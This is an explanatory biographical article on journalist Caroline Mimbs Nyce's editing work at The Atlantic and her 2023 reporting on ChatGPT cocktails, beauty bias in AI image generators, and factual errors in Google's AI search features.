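# Caroline Mimbs Nyce: career at The Atlantic and reporting on generative AI

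## From software copywriting to The Atlantic's flagship newsletter, up to 2022

Caroline Mimbs Nyce is an American journalist who rose through editing and newsletter jobs at The Atlantic and later wrote about technology there. Readers interested in AI are most likely to see the name on articles about generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other media from patterns learned in large collections of existing material. Some of those articles cover chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer requests in conversational language.

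Little of Nyce's early career is on the public record. The fullest account is a two-paragraph profile from the Online News Association, a nonprofit membership group for digital journalists, which lists Nyce's jobs in order but without dates. The profile is also undated, but the web address of its photograph suggests an upload in March 2022, and its present tense probably describes Nyce's work at about that time. People usually supply such biographies themselves, so this one is a good guide to what Nyce did but a weaker guide to how much it mattered.

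### First jobs and the climb up the masthead

Nyce started out at the software company Atlassian, writing copy for Jira, a program teams use to assign and track tasks. The profile does not specify whether this was advertising text or the wording inside the program. Nyce then held an editorial fellowship, a temporary junior post that is often a first job in journalism, at National Journal. The publication covers politics and policy in Washington, and in those years it had the same parent company as The Atlantic, where Nyce went next.

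From that point, The Atlantic's mastheads, its official lists of staff and their titles, help with dates. The University of North Texas web archive holds several, and the earliest to include Nyce lists her among seven assistant editors. Its archive address is dated July 2016, but the text must be later because it names Jeffrey Goldberg as editor in chief, and he was given that job in October of that year, according to CNN's *Jeffrey Goldberg named as The Atlantic's new editor-in-chief* (2016). Nyce was therefore an assistant editor at some point after 11 October 2016, though she may well have arrived earlier.

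The evidence for Nyce's next title, associate editor, is weaker. Transgender Map's *The Atlantic vs. transgender people* reproduces a masthead that lists her as one of ten associate editors. The site, which is critical of the magazine, posted the list to show who was in charge when The Atlantic ran a 2018 article that the site considers transphobic. The copy has no capture date, so only the site dates it to 2018. Still, the site's criticism of the magazine gives it no reason to alter a junior editor's title, and the list is consistent with earlier and later archived mastheads. Stephanie Hayes, for instance, also moves from assistant to associate editor.

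By December 2020 The Atlantic listed Nyce as one of three senior associate editors, and she had the same title on its January 2021 masthead. Her second promotion therefore came between the Transgender Map list and the end of 2020, and can't be dated more precisely. Of the seven assistant editors on the first masthead, only Nyce, Hayes and Amy Weiss-Meyer were still listed four years later. Hayes had become deputy research chief and Weiss-Meyer a deputy managing editor. Nyce's title, unlike theirs, indicates her rank but not her specific job.

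Later mastheads are hard to find because, according to Transgender Map, the magazine stopped publishing its staff list in July 2021. The Online News Association's 2022 participant directory still lists Nyce as a senior associate editor, based in Los Angeles.

### Audience engagement

Nyce's early work at The Atlantic was in audience engagement, though this isn't clear from any of these titles. Audience engagement is newsroom work on how stories reach readers, through headlines, search, social media and traffic data. It was an ordinary newsroom specialty by the early 2020s. For example, the association's weekly email in March 2022 listed an opening for an audience engagement editor at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette.

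Nyce's part in it was teaching. The Online News Association profile credits her with leading training across the newsroom in headline writing, search strategy, basic analytics and social media. These subjects are closely related. Print readers have already picked up the magazine and see the headline with its article and a picture, but an online headline often appears alone in search results or a social feed, where a stranger uses it to decide whether to click.

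Search engine optimization, or SEO, is the practice of writing and arranging pages so that a search engine can match them to what people type. People type names and plain questions, so a witty headline that leaves out the subject's name may never reach readers looking for the story. Such a headline has a better chance on social media, where people aren't looking for the article and curiosity matters more. Analytics show an editor how many people came, from where, and sometimes how long they stayed. An editor who can read those figures can replace a weak headline the same afternoon.

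The job required a working knowledge of how search engines and social platforms send readers to publishers. A persistent worry about this sort of work is that editors who watch traffic start commissioning stories to attract it. Nothing in the record indicates where Nyce stood on that, how many colleagues attended the training, or whether their headlines changed.

The dates are missing here too, but the profile lists audience engagement before both the newsletter and the magazine's iPhone app. The app came out in late 2019, which suggests that the training took place mostly before then.

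### The iPhone app

The profile says Nyce served on the "cross-departmental team" that developed and launched the app. The magazine's own award entry, Shorty Awards' *The Atlantic iOS App*, describes the project. The previous app had offered a standard news feed and replicas of the print edition. The team began by interviewing readers about why they came to The Atlantic and, according to the entry, had not decided in advance to build an app. It also adopted Agile methods, in which a group builds software in short rounds and revises the plan after each one. Software teams commonly use Jira to track such work, so Nyce would have found at least some of the vocabulary familiar.

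The magazine was hiring a lot of software people in these years. Its masthead listed six people in engineering jobs in 2016 and more than 25 in December 2020. The later masthead also listed product managers and designers, roles that were rare on the earlier one.

The main result of this work was a home screen called Today. Each morning, editors chose a small set of stories and linked them with conversational text that led readers through the selection in order. A Monday edition might catch people up on a lot of news, and a Saturday one might offer long reads for breakfast. Each story came with an estimated reading time. Today was open to nonsubscribers too. A second screen, Latest, was for people who just wanted to scan the newest articles.

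The entry reports that the new app's weekly audience was more than three times the old one's, and that over a third of users opened it at least three times a week. Apple made it App of the Day in February 2020. The audience figures are the magazine's own, from a document written to win a prize. The comparison with the old app also means less without knowing how small its audience was, and the entry reports only that the new app reached "tens of thousands more users." Readers favored different stories on Today, where an editor had arranged them. Coverage of the coronavirus and the Trump presidency regularly dominated the most-read list on the magazine's website, while the most-tapped item on Today was frequently a happiness column or an essay from the archive.

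The app won a 2021 Shorty Award, a prize for social media and digital work. The profile calls the award "best news app," but the awards site lists the app as the winner in Books & News, with an audience honor in the same category. The entry lists no team members, so Nyce's contribution is unknown. She may have written for Today, advised on how readers would find it, or done something else.

### The Atlantic Daily

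The profile also says that Nyce "writes the organization's flagship newsletter" without naming it. The newsletter is The Atlantic Daily, an email that guides subscribers through the magazine's recent work. Blogs reposted two issues from the first weeks of the pandemic, and both end by crediting Nyce as the writer.

The earlier of them dates from March 2020. At the end of that edition of *The Atlantic Daily*, Nyce (2020) suggested that people stuck at home spend the weekend holding a PowerPoint party over video, and linked to instructions from a group of eighth graders. Nyce then recommended a true story about "the mobster who bought his kid a minor-league hockey team" to anyone who wanted to read about something other than the virus. The line leaves out the names of the mobster and the team, which are the words somebody would type into a search box. This works in an email because the subscriber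 has already opened it, and the missing names are a reason to click.

The same issue included a request for readers to write in about how the pandemic had affected their family life, such as child care and relationships with partners. The newsletter therefore collected material as well as distributing it, and the magazine could use the replies in its coverage of the pandemic's effects on home life.

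An April issue of *The Atlantic Daily* followed the same format. In four sentences, Nyce (2020) pointed readers who had run out of things to watch toward Harvard's free online humanities courses, borrowed a phrase from the magazine's critic about who would enjoy them, and added that they took only a few hours a week. Writing the item meant reading the critic's article, deciding what a tired person would want from it that evening, and condensing it, then doing the same for the other items in the email. The recurring slot, the "Atlantic-approved" quarantine activity, needed a new suggestion each time it ran.

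The April credit line for Nyce's newsletter lists Michael Owen as editor and acknowledges help from Haley Weiss and Isabel Fattal. The December 2020 masthead lists Owen as a deputy editor, one of the more senior newsroom positions, and Fattal as an assistant editor, the rank at which Nyce first appears. Much like the app's Today screen, the newsletter required an editor to choose from colleagues' journalism and guide readers from one piece to the next in a friendly voice.

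It is unclear when Nyce took over the newsletter, but she had done so by the March 2020 issue. The profile's use of the present tense "writes" suggests that she still had the job two years later. By then she was also advising on digital strategy projects, which the profile mentions but does not describe.

The profile exists because Nyce joined a training program, the Online News Association's Women's Leadership Accelerator. *Introducing the 2022 cohort of the Women's Leadership Accelerator*, from the association, names her among 26 participants from six countries who would receive a year of leadership and management training, coaching, and advice on career problems. The association had run leadership training for women since 2015, and grants, chiefly from the Dow Jones Foundation, covered the tuition. Its newsletter, *Meet the 2022 Women's Leadership Accelerator cohort* (2022), introduced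 the group on 16 March. Nyce's background was typical of the group, which included many audience editors, engagement producers and product managers. Only one of the 26, Uli Köppen of the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, had AI in her job title when the group was announced, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

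## Moving to technology writing and testing AI tools, 2022 to 2023

### The change of role

Nyce moved into technology writing between spring 2022 and spring 2023. At the start of that period, Nyce was still writing The Atlantic Daily as a senior associate editor, according to the Online News Association profile. On 19 April 2023, Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT Can Create Unique Drink Recipes* summarized an Atlantic article by Nyce about getting cocktail recipes from ChatGPT. That Atlantic article is the earliest on AI with a confirmed Nyce byline.

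A start date of 2022 for the AI coverage therefore looks too early. ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year, which left little time to write about it. Nyce may still have moved to technology writing in 2022 and spent some months on other technology stories first, and an earlier AI byline may yet turn up.

Nyce's new title is uncertain. Inquirer Technology calls her "a writer from The Atlantic," which could describe anyone with a byline there, and the magazine stopped publishing its staff list in 2021.

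At The Atlantic, one desk covered technology, science and health. Editor & Publisher's *The Atlantic announces hire of Charlie Warzel as staff writer* is undated but probably comes from late 2022, because it says Warzel became a contributing writer in November 2021 and treats the pandemic as ongoing. Warzel was to cover technology, especially online extremism and the most powerful platforms, while continuing to write Galaxy Brain, a subscriber newsletter. Damon Beres had recently joined as a senior editor focused on tech. The announcement doesn't mention Nyce, which means little because it lists new hires and Nyce had been at the magazine for years.

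Several of Nyce's colleagues also wrote about AI. Derek Thompson covered ChatGPT before she did. Karen Hao, a former engineer and data scientist who had been senior AI editor at MIT Technology Review, became a contributing writer on AI in September 2023 (Roush, 2023, *Hao joins The Atlantic as contributing writer covering AI*). Alex Reisner, who has a programming background, investigated the hidden data that companies use to train their models and was promoted to staff writer in 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Reisner named staff writer at The Atlantic*). Nyce's two confirmed AI articles from 2023 are lighter, and each begins with something an ordinary person might try at home.

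### Asking a chatbot for a drink

The cocktail article began when Nyce tried and failed to get a grocery list out of ChatGPT. She complained to Thompson, who said he had been using it in almost the opposite way, by telling it what was in his pantry and asking for a cocktail. Nyce tried this and got a refreshing mocktail with seltzer and jalapeño. She concluded that ChatGPT was bad at collecting and organizing information from websites but good at combining familiar things in new ways.

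An extract from The Atlantic's *You Should Ask a Chatbot to Make You a Drink* on Northeastern University's website explains why. The extract has no byline, but Inquirer Technology's summary of Nyce's article includes the same examples. ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of internet text which words tend to go together. Kathleen Creel, a professor of philosophy and computer science at Northeastern, described it as choosing its next word from a list of candidates, where one might have a 60 percent chance of being a good choice, another 20 percent and a third 5 percent. The program doesn't always pick the top candidate. It will finish "When it rains, it ..." with "pours," but may offer "drizzles" if a user pushes for alternatives.

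A chatbot's maker can adjust this randomness, usually with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the original odds, so Creel's 60 percent word is 12 times as likely to be chosen as the 5 percent word. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of that ratio, reducing it to about 3.5, so the less likely word comes up much more often. An unexpected item is a nuisance on a grocery list, but it might be a good addition to a drink, like the jalapeño.

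Daniel Rockmore, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, gave Nyce the rule of thumb that chatbots suit tasks with no single right answer. A cocktail may be terrible, he said, but "you kind of can't get a wrong cocktail." This is mostly persuasive, although a cocktail would surely be wrong if it contained something a guest was allergic to.

For the article, Nyce's editor also tested ChatGPT's limits with a deliberately awful set of ingredients: Aperol, gin, half a beer and a sack of frozen peas. It proposed a "Beer-Gin Spritz" with the peas as a garnish. Many cocktails contain vegetables, so the suggestion follows a familiar pattern, but a person would probably have refused. Giorgio Franceschelli, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Bologna, thought ChatGPT couldn't achieve what he called transformational creativity, meaning ideas that nobody could previously have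 conceived.

Some outside evidence supports the more modest claim that the drinks can be good. Inquirer Technology describes an evening at Axelrad, a beer garden in Houston, where customers ranked ChatGPT's cocktails against those of human bartenders. The contest ended in a tie, and ChatGPT's version of the house blackberry drink beat the original. The contest was a bar promotion, though, and Inquirer Technology doesn't report how many people voted or whether they knew which drink was which.

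By 2026, parts of the article's description of ChatGPT were badly out of date. The article calls it "a dismal grocery shopper" that had struggled with basic math, but the strongest models now prove new theorems. Chatbots also routinely search the web while answering, so they depend less on what they learned in training.

Chatbots that look things up still make some mistakes of the grocery-list kind. In TVREV's *If You Knew It Was Closed Why Did You Suggest I Go*, a traveler used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on a three-week trip. They were often helpful, but they also recommended closed museums and restaurants that did not exist. Afar's *If You’re Using AI to Plan Your Travel* describes asking Perplexity about the walk from Prince's Paisley Park studio to a restaurant. Perplexity described the walk as short, but Google Maps put it at 38 minutes along a busy highway. Both articles are undated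 and these products change every few months, so neither is a reliable guide to error rates in late 2026. Rockmore's distinction still fits both cases, because they involve questions with factual answers, such as whether a museum is open.

### "AI Has a Hotness Problem"

Nyce's next confirmed AI article, *AI Has a Hotness Problem*, was about AI-generated images. It came out shortly before 14 November 2023, when Schonauer (2023) pointed photographers to it in *What We're Reading*. The article's introduction divides the people in these images into the gorgeous and the "wrinkled, bug-eyed freak."

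Nyce had asked image generators for pictures of people. Plugged In's *AI Influencers Bode Ill for Self-Esteem* quotes her description of the results: "most were above-average hot, if not drop-dead gorgeous. None was downright ugly." Adobe Firefly produced the people in the article's illustration, but neither Schonauer nor Plugged In reports which generators Nyce tried, how she worded the prompts or how many images she generated.

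Nyce's trial produced no freaks, which seems to contradict the introduction. They probably appear when somebody asks for them. The Persistent, a newsletter that later looked at the same problem, found that most AI pictures of "ugly" women showed either a beautiful woman with slightly messy hair or a grotesque one with hollow cheeks and eyes set very far apart. The range between these extremes, where most people fall, seems to be missing.

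*Santa Is a Smokeshow Now*, a holiday page by the advertising agency R/GA about implausibly handsome Santas, gives the fullest summary of the article's explanations. It credits The Atlantic for a point about training data, the images from which a model learns. One popular collection, CelebA, consists of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, many of whom are famous partly for their looks, and professionals often took the pictures. R/GA adds that generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E also learn from ordinary people's selfies, which are flattering too because people tend to post the ones they like. A model trained on such pictures would learn polished faces as the norm. CelebA illustrates the point but is only weak evidence about any particular product, since R/GA does not link it to a specific commercial generator.

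Users' preferences may add to the effect. According to R/GA, Adobe uses data on the most downloaded Firefly images to inform the model. If people usually download the best-looking of several faces, the next version will produce more faces like it, and users will then choose among those. This can narrow the range of faces without anyone intending it.

The article's other explanation comes from Lisa DeBruine, a psychologist at the University of Glasgow, who told The Atlantic that average faces are generally more attractive than unusual ones. "Average" here means a midpoint between many faces. Blending a hundred portraits fades out one person's crooked nose and another's scar, leaving a smooth, symmetrical face. R/GA applies this to generators, which it says tend to combine faces. The comparison is loose, because a generator doesn't literally overlay photographs. But if averaging contributes,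 replacing celebrity photographs with ordinary snapshots in the training data wouldn't fully fix the problem, because a generator that learned from a perfectly representative crowd would still produce people who were better-looking than most of the crowd.

Nyce's trial couldn't separate these causes. One afternoon with a generator is enough to show that attractive people come up without any special effort by the user, but the trial couldn't establish how often they do, or whether the faces were more attractive than those in an ordinary stock-photo library. Nyce both judged the faces' attractiveness and wrote the article.

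Two other writers got similar results. Plugged In's Emily Tsiao, who set out to check Nyce's claim, asked Microsoft's Copilot for a freckled redhead typing at a desk and found all four resulting women gorgeous. But a generator that made gorgeous people only half the time would still produce four out of four about once in 16 attempts. The Persistent's writer asked another service, DeepAI, for ten women and ten men. All the women were beautiful, while the men had more wrinkles, gray hair and receding hairlines, so the tendency toward "hotness" may be stronger for women. R/GA's Santas are not evidence for Nyce's claim, because the agency generated more than 1,000 images and picked out the handsome ones.

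### Larger tests of the claim

Delaney Thibodeau and colleagues at the University of Toronto ran probably the closest thing to a controlled version of Nyce's trial. They collected 120 images using plain prompts for "a full-body portrait photo image of a female" or "of a male." University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body* identifies the generators as Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes* reports that more than 90 percent of the images had blemish-free skin, symmetrical faces and neat, shiny hair. There were no women over 40, no bald men and no physically disabled people. The sample is small, but the researchers counted features that other people can check, and those features largely match what DeBruine's explanation would predict.

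In November 2025, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues published a bigger study, *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*. They wrote 1,496 short descriptions of men, women and non-binary people, balancing flattering, unflattering and neutral traits by using GPT-4 to sort the adjectives. Some descriptions were subjective, such as "charming man," and others factual, such as "man with blue eyes."

The researchers fed each description to two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, which is from the image company Freepik. They also had language models expand each description into a longer text and fed that to the same generators. This produced four images per description, or 5,984 in all. The researchers then chose 300 descriptions and recruited 60 people to rate the 1,200 matching images, with three raters for each image. The raters were heavy social media users aged 20 to 35 who lived in the UK.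 The researchers recruited only women and non-binary people, partly because sexualized imagery affects them disproportionately.

The clearest results concern age and skin. Raters placed 74 percent of the images in the 18 to 34 age range and 86.5 percent in the three lightest categories of a six-step skin scale, including 45.2 percent in the lightest. They agreed with one another fairly well on both questions.

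According to the study's abstract, 22 percent of images "contained explicit content," but this overstates the data. Raters scored each image from 1 to 6 for nudity or sexualization, and 22 percent scored in the upper half, so some of those images may have been only suggestive. Still, 22 percent is high for prompts that mostly described noses, hair and skin, especially since Freepik had trained F-Lite only on images marked safe for work.

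The title's claim about erasing ugliness had weaker support, which Dinkar and colleagues call mixed. They expected the generators to resist unflattering traits, for example by producing a small nose when asked for a big one. But when they asked raters how well each image matched its description, the ratings did not differ significantly overall between flattering, unflattering and neutral prompts. In their reading, unflattering descriptions of women produced some of the best matches. They do show individual failures, including women with full lips where the prompt asked for narrow ones and apparently smooth-skinned men where it asked for deep wrinkles.

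The study therefore supports Nyce only in part. Its generators favored young, light-skinned people, which fits a narrow ideal of beauty, but nobody asked the raters whether the people were attractive. The closest questions were whether an image seemed to have a beauty filter and whether it looked "exaggeratedly ugly," and raters agreed poorly on both. The prompts were also unlike a casual user's, since two-thirds of the rated descriptions included deliberately flattering or unflattering traits. The smaller Toronto study is better evidence for the claim that a plain request produces an image of a good-looking person.

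Dinkar and colleagues add a possible cause missing from R/GA's summary of Nyce's article. Many image generators accept a "negative prompt," a list of things to keep out of the picture. People use it to prevent extra limbs and mangled hands, but published guides often go further. Freepik's suggestions for F-Lite include "disfigured face," and the guidance for another realistic image model lists "ugly." A user who pastes in one of these lists is asking for better-looking people, perhaps without noticing. The researchers left negative prompts out of their tests, so they did not measure the effect.

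## Reporting on AI in search from 2023, and work since

### A chatbot's mistake at the top of Google

Nyce's third confirmed AI article of 2023 began when she asked Google for an African country starting with K. Google returned a paragraph stating that none of the continent's 54 recognized countries did, and that the closest was Kenya, which "is actually spelled with a 'K' sound."

The article came out in November, at about the same time as "AI Has a Hotness Problem," and has appeared under two headlines: The Atlantic's *AI Search Is Turning Into the Problem Everyone Worried About* (2023) and "Google's Relationship With Facts Is Getting Wobblier," which Best of AI used for a machine-written summary. Nyce's authorship is not in doubt. Mazur (2023), who made the website that the wrong answer came from, wrote in *Emergent Mind in The Atlantic* that an editor at the magazine had seen the answer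 and asked Nyce to look into it. Nyce interviewed him for the article.

The paragraph about Kenya was a featured snippet, a passage that Google takes from a website and shows above its search results, with a link to the source. ChatGPT had written it, and Mazur's site, Emergent Mind, had published it while teaching people about AI and its flaws. Google's crawlers, which collect web pages for the search engine, copied the text, and an algorithm chose it as the answer to the question. The technology site Futurism had reported the result by August 2023. Somebody also quoted the passage on Hacker News, a technology message board, and by the time Nyce searched, Google was linking there instead.

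The snippet presented as an answer a passage that a site about AI's flaws had used as an example of a mistake. Nyce asked Chirag Shah, who teaches information and computer science at the University of Washington, about the case. He saw this style of presentation as the problem, because it suggests to people that they don't need to look at the source. The passage also looked like a good answer because it repeated the terms of the question and gave a precise number of countries. This may have made an algorithm that matches text to questions more likely to select it.

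In the Kenya example, ChatGPT made the original mistake, and Google's older snippet feature copied it from the web. Google could have shown the snippet even if its own AI model made no mistakes. CJR, a magazine about journalism, later cited the example as a case of a language model inventing things and described Google's results, not quite accurately, as "powered by ChatGPT."

### Google's reply, and its own AI answers

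Google knew about the Kenya snippet and left it up. Pandu Nayak, a vice president for search, told Nyce that the company removes a snippet by hand if it breaks a policy, for example by including hate speech. If a snippet is false but harmless, Google works on the underlying algorithm instead. Nayak said employees can't check the results one by one because 15 percent of each day's searches are new to Google.

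This is a reasonable use of engineers' time, but it left a known falsehood at the top of the page for about three months. It also relies on somebody spotting the harmful cases. Around the time the article came out, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact alerted Mazur to another snippet from Emergent Mind. Google had taken a creative-writing example about the health benefits of eating glass and presented it as an answer. Mazur quickly deleted the page in case anyone took it for medical advice.

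Nyce, who had once taught colleagues search strategy, also considers in the article who might cause such errors on purpose. A high place in Google's results brings visitors and advertising money, so publishers of junk have a reason to produce AI-written pages in bulk. Nayak said that Google keeps about 99 percent of spam out of its results. The effect of the remaining 1 percent depends on how much spam there is, and chatbots make it much cheaper to write.

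Nyce then tried Google's experimental Search Generative Experience, or SGE, in which Google's own AI wrote the answer. It made the Kenya mistake too. Its answer included both the 54 countries and the "'K' sound," which suggests that it had drawn on the same text rather than making a new error. Asked about a celebrity divorce, SGE began with the couple's official statement but then presented an anonymous rumor from a magazine as fact. It also invented a family relationship for Nyce and cited an obituary that did not support the claim.

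A Google representative attributed the last error to a "false premise" search, a question that assumes something untrue, and argued that a person who cared about the answer would click the link and check. But the Kenya question had no false premise, and the divorce question apparently had none either. Google did block the tool from answering questions on some subjects where misinformation is common. SGE gave no answer when Nyce asked whether people should wear face masks.

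The Atlantic suggests that Google "may be the least reliable it's ever been for clear, accessible facts." A few searches can't establish that, and the article cites a similar error from 2017, when a snippet named Barack Obama as king of America. Its point about staffing is also weak. Google had just cut at least 40 jobs in its news division, which Nyce took as a sign that it was not investing more in fact-checking partnerships. But Nyce acknowledged that it was unclear who had left, and Google said the cuts had no effect on its work against misinformation. The Kenya case is the stronger contribution because it traces one chatbot's error through two websites and into two Google features.

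One remedy in the article is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up published material and uses it to write or check an answer. Google said it already used similar techniques. They help correct a model's errors when the web pages they retrieve are accurate. In the Kenya example, a web page contained the error, so retrieving it could have made the answer worse.

### The 2024 warning about health searches

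Google added these features to its main search engine in May 2024 under the name AI Overviews. About a week later, The Atlantic published *Google Is Playing a Dangerous Game With AI Search* (2024). Nyce may have written it, since it continues the subject of the 2023 article, but her byline is unconfirmed. The website Practice Source reposted the opening without an author's name.

An AI Overview appears in the same place on the page as a snippet. A snippet quotes one page, so a reader can follow the link and find the same words in context. An Overview is new text that Google's AI writes, often from several pages. Like a snippet, it can repeat a source's mistake, but it can also misstate an accurate source or combine two true statements into a false one. The article's writer searched "Can you die from too much caffeine?" and got four paragraphs citing five sources. Checking that answer properly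 would mean reading all five pages and working out which one each claim came from.

Users had already found many errors. Overviews had reportedly stated that dogs had played in the NFL and that President Andrew Johnson, who died in 1875, held 14 degrees from the University of Wisconsin at Madison. They had also described rocks as safe to eat, and chicken as safe once it reached 102 degrees, far below the 165 degrees Fahrenheit that US food-safety agencies recommend. The chicken temperature is more worrying than the claim about dogs, which few people will believe, because someone who doesn't know the correct temperature has no reason to doubt it.

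This is largely why the article treats health as a special risk. People search for symptoms because they don't know what is wrong with them, and a mistake can hurt them. The older results offered so many possible diagnoses that researchers coined the word "cyberchondria" for the resulting anxiety, but those results did at least show that there were several possibilities. *Invisible prescribers* (van Kolfschooten and Gross, 2025) argues similarly that, for doctors, a single answer that seems definitive replaces the work of comparing sources. Health searches are also common. Google put them at about 7 percent of all searches in 2019, according to The Decoder.

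Google defended Overviews at the launch mainly as a convenience. Liz Reid, head of its search team, said Overviews would appear for complex questions and not for simple searches that a link could satisfy, CJR reported. Reid asked why Google wouldn't want to give people answers if technology could provide them. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, added that many users still clicked on links after reading an AI summary.

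Google soon had to scale back the feature a little. One Overview told people whose cheese was sliding off their pizza to use glue, an idea from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. Google removed that answer, but The Decoder found that a slightly different search brought the glue back. That makes Nayak's policy of fixing the algorithm instead of individual answers look more sensible. By the end of the episode, the New York Times had run the headline "Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws," which the AI Incident Database lists among its press reports.

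### Later evidence on accuracy

A Guardian investigation, which the OECD logged on 2 January 2026, tested the health warning most directly. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) lists dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease. According to Futurism's *Dangerous Advice*, one Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, when doctors recommend the opposite, and others got information about women's cancer tests badly wrong.

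The error in the liver example is subtler. Answers to searches for the normal range of a liver blood test gave many numbers with little context and did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Each number might have been right for some patients, but a person with liver disease could compare a test result with the wrong range, conclude that nothing was wrong and put off seeing a doctor.

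Google disputed the findings. It told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the answers, as far as it could tell, linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice, according to Search Engine Journal. It also said that the "vast majority" of Overviews were factual and helpful, and that their accuracy was "on a par" with features such as snippets. Being as accurate as snippets is a modest claim, given Nyce's experience with Kenya. Tom's Guide took its headline, *'We work to make broad improvements'*, from Google's response, which resembles the company's 2023 statement to Nyce about working on "improvements for a broad range of queries."

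Google nevertheless removed the Overviews for some of the liver searches. Gizmodo reported that those searches then showed short excerpts from the ordinary results, which is roughly what Google had shown before it added AI.

The Guardian's examples show that harmful answers existed, but they don't show how common those answers were, because reporters look for failures. Google's "vast majority" describes frequency but is vague, since it could mean 80 percent or 99.9 percent. The consumer site The Senior List tried a more systematic check, using 780 searches, mainly about medical treatments. eMarketer's *Google’s AI Overviews deliver incomplete answers to some health searches* reports that an Overview appeared for about a quarter of them, or roughly 195. Six healthcare providers judged the risk of each answer to older adults and found that Overviews were often incomplete or flawed.

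Leaving out information is a less serious fault than stating something false. In The Senior List's *Navigating Health Information in the AI Era*, for example, the experts partly agreed with an Overview suggesting that some plants might help with edema (swelling from fluid in the body), but objected that it left out important details. A panel that marks answers down for missing context will find more problems than one that counts only false statements, so its results can't be read as an error rate.

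Analyses by the New York Times and the AI company Oumi found that about 9 to 15 percent of AI Overviews were wrong or unsupported, according to the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), an April entry with an AI-written summary. The figure covers searches in general, so the rate for health searches could be higher or lower. It also includes unsupported answers, some of which may have been true.

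Google's claim is compatible with this estimate, because 85 to 91 percent is a large majority. But if errors were spread evenly and independently, someone who read ten Overviews would have a 61 percent chance of seeing at least one faulty answer at a 9 percent error rate, and an 80 percent chance at a 15 percent error rate.

How much this matters depends on whether people check. Nayak had told Nyce that snippets were "usually an invitation to learn more," and that some people would look beyond an SGE answer too. The Pew Research Center later studied the browsing of 900 US adults. 404 Media's *Google’s AI Is Destroying Search, the Internet, and Your Brain* reports that people in the study who saw an AI summary were less likely to click through to other websites, and that they clicked a link inside the summary only 1 percent of the time. Some of that gap may be because Google shows summaries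 for questions that need only a short answer, but 1 percent is still very low for a safeguard Google was relying on.

### AI search in 2026

AI answers are now a routine part of Google. eWeek's *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It* describes two studies from 2026. In the first, Overviews appeared for 13.7 percent of trending searches but for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions, like the ones about Kenya and caffeine. The second found Overviews on 51.5 percent of a representative set of real searches. In the first study, nearly 30 percent of the pages that Overviews cited were missing from the first page of ordinary results, so a reader who scrolled down to check an answer would often find different sources.

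Google has since gone further, with a new search bar that gives AI-written answers in place of links. On Point discussed the change in *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*. In an interview for *Even If You Hate AI, You Will Use Google AI Search*, Reid conceded that the technology was "certainly not perfect by any stretch" but said errors were less common than before. That is plausible, because the underlying models have improved a lot since 2024.

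Publishers are now threatening to block Google. The Ringer (2026) reported in August that sites had to let Google use their content for AI if they wanted to appear in its search results. The chief executive of the publisher People Inc. said that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table," and USA Today was also considering it. If the more careful publishers withdraw, Google's AI answers could become less accurate, because they will have to rely more on sources like old Reddit jokes.

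### Nyce's work after 2023

The 2023 article about Google is the latest one on AI with a confirmed byline by Nyce. The Atlantic kept covering the subjects she had written about, and a later article, *A Generation of AI Guinea Pigs*, could be hers. It is about Ed, a learning platform with a chatbot in the form of a smiling sun. The Los Angeles school district introduced Ed in spring 2024 and was testing it in 100 schools. Ed could answer questions about a child's courses, grades and attendance. Mizuko Ito, who studies children and technology at the University of California, Irvine, told the magazine that children tend to experiment with new technology while adults panic and try to limit it. The university's web page about the article quotes Ito but doesn't name the writer.

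Nyce's current position is unconfirmed. Her Online News Association profile describes the newsletter job she held around 2022. The latest firm evidence of her position is from 17 November 2023, when Mazur called her one of The Atlantic's reporters.
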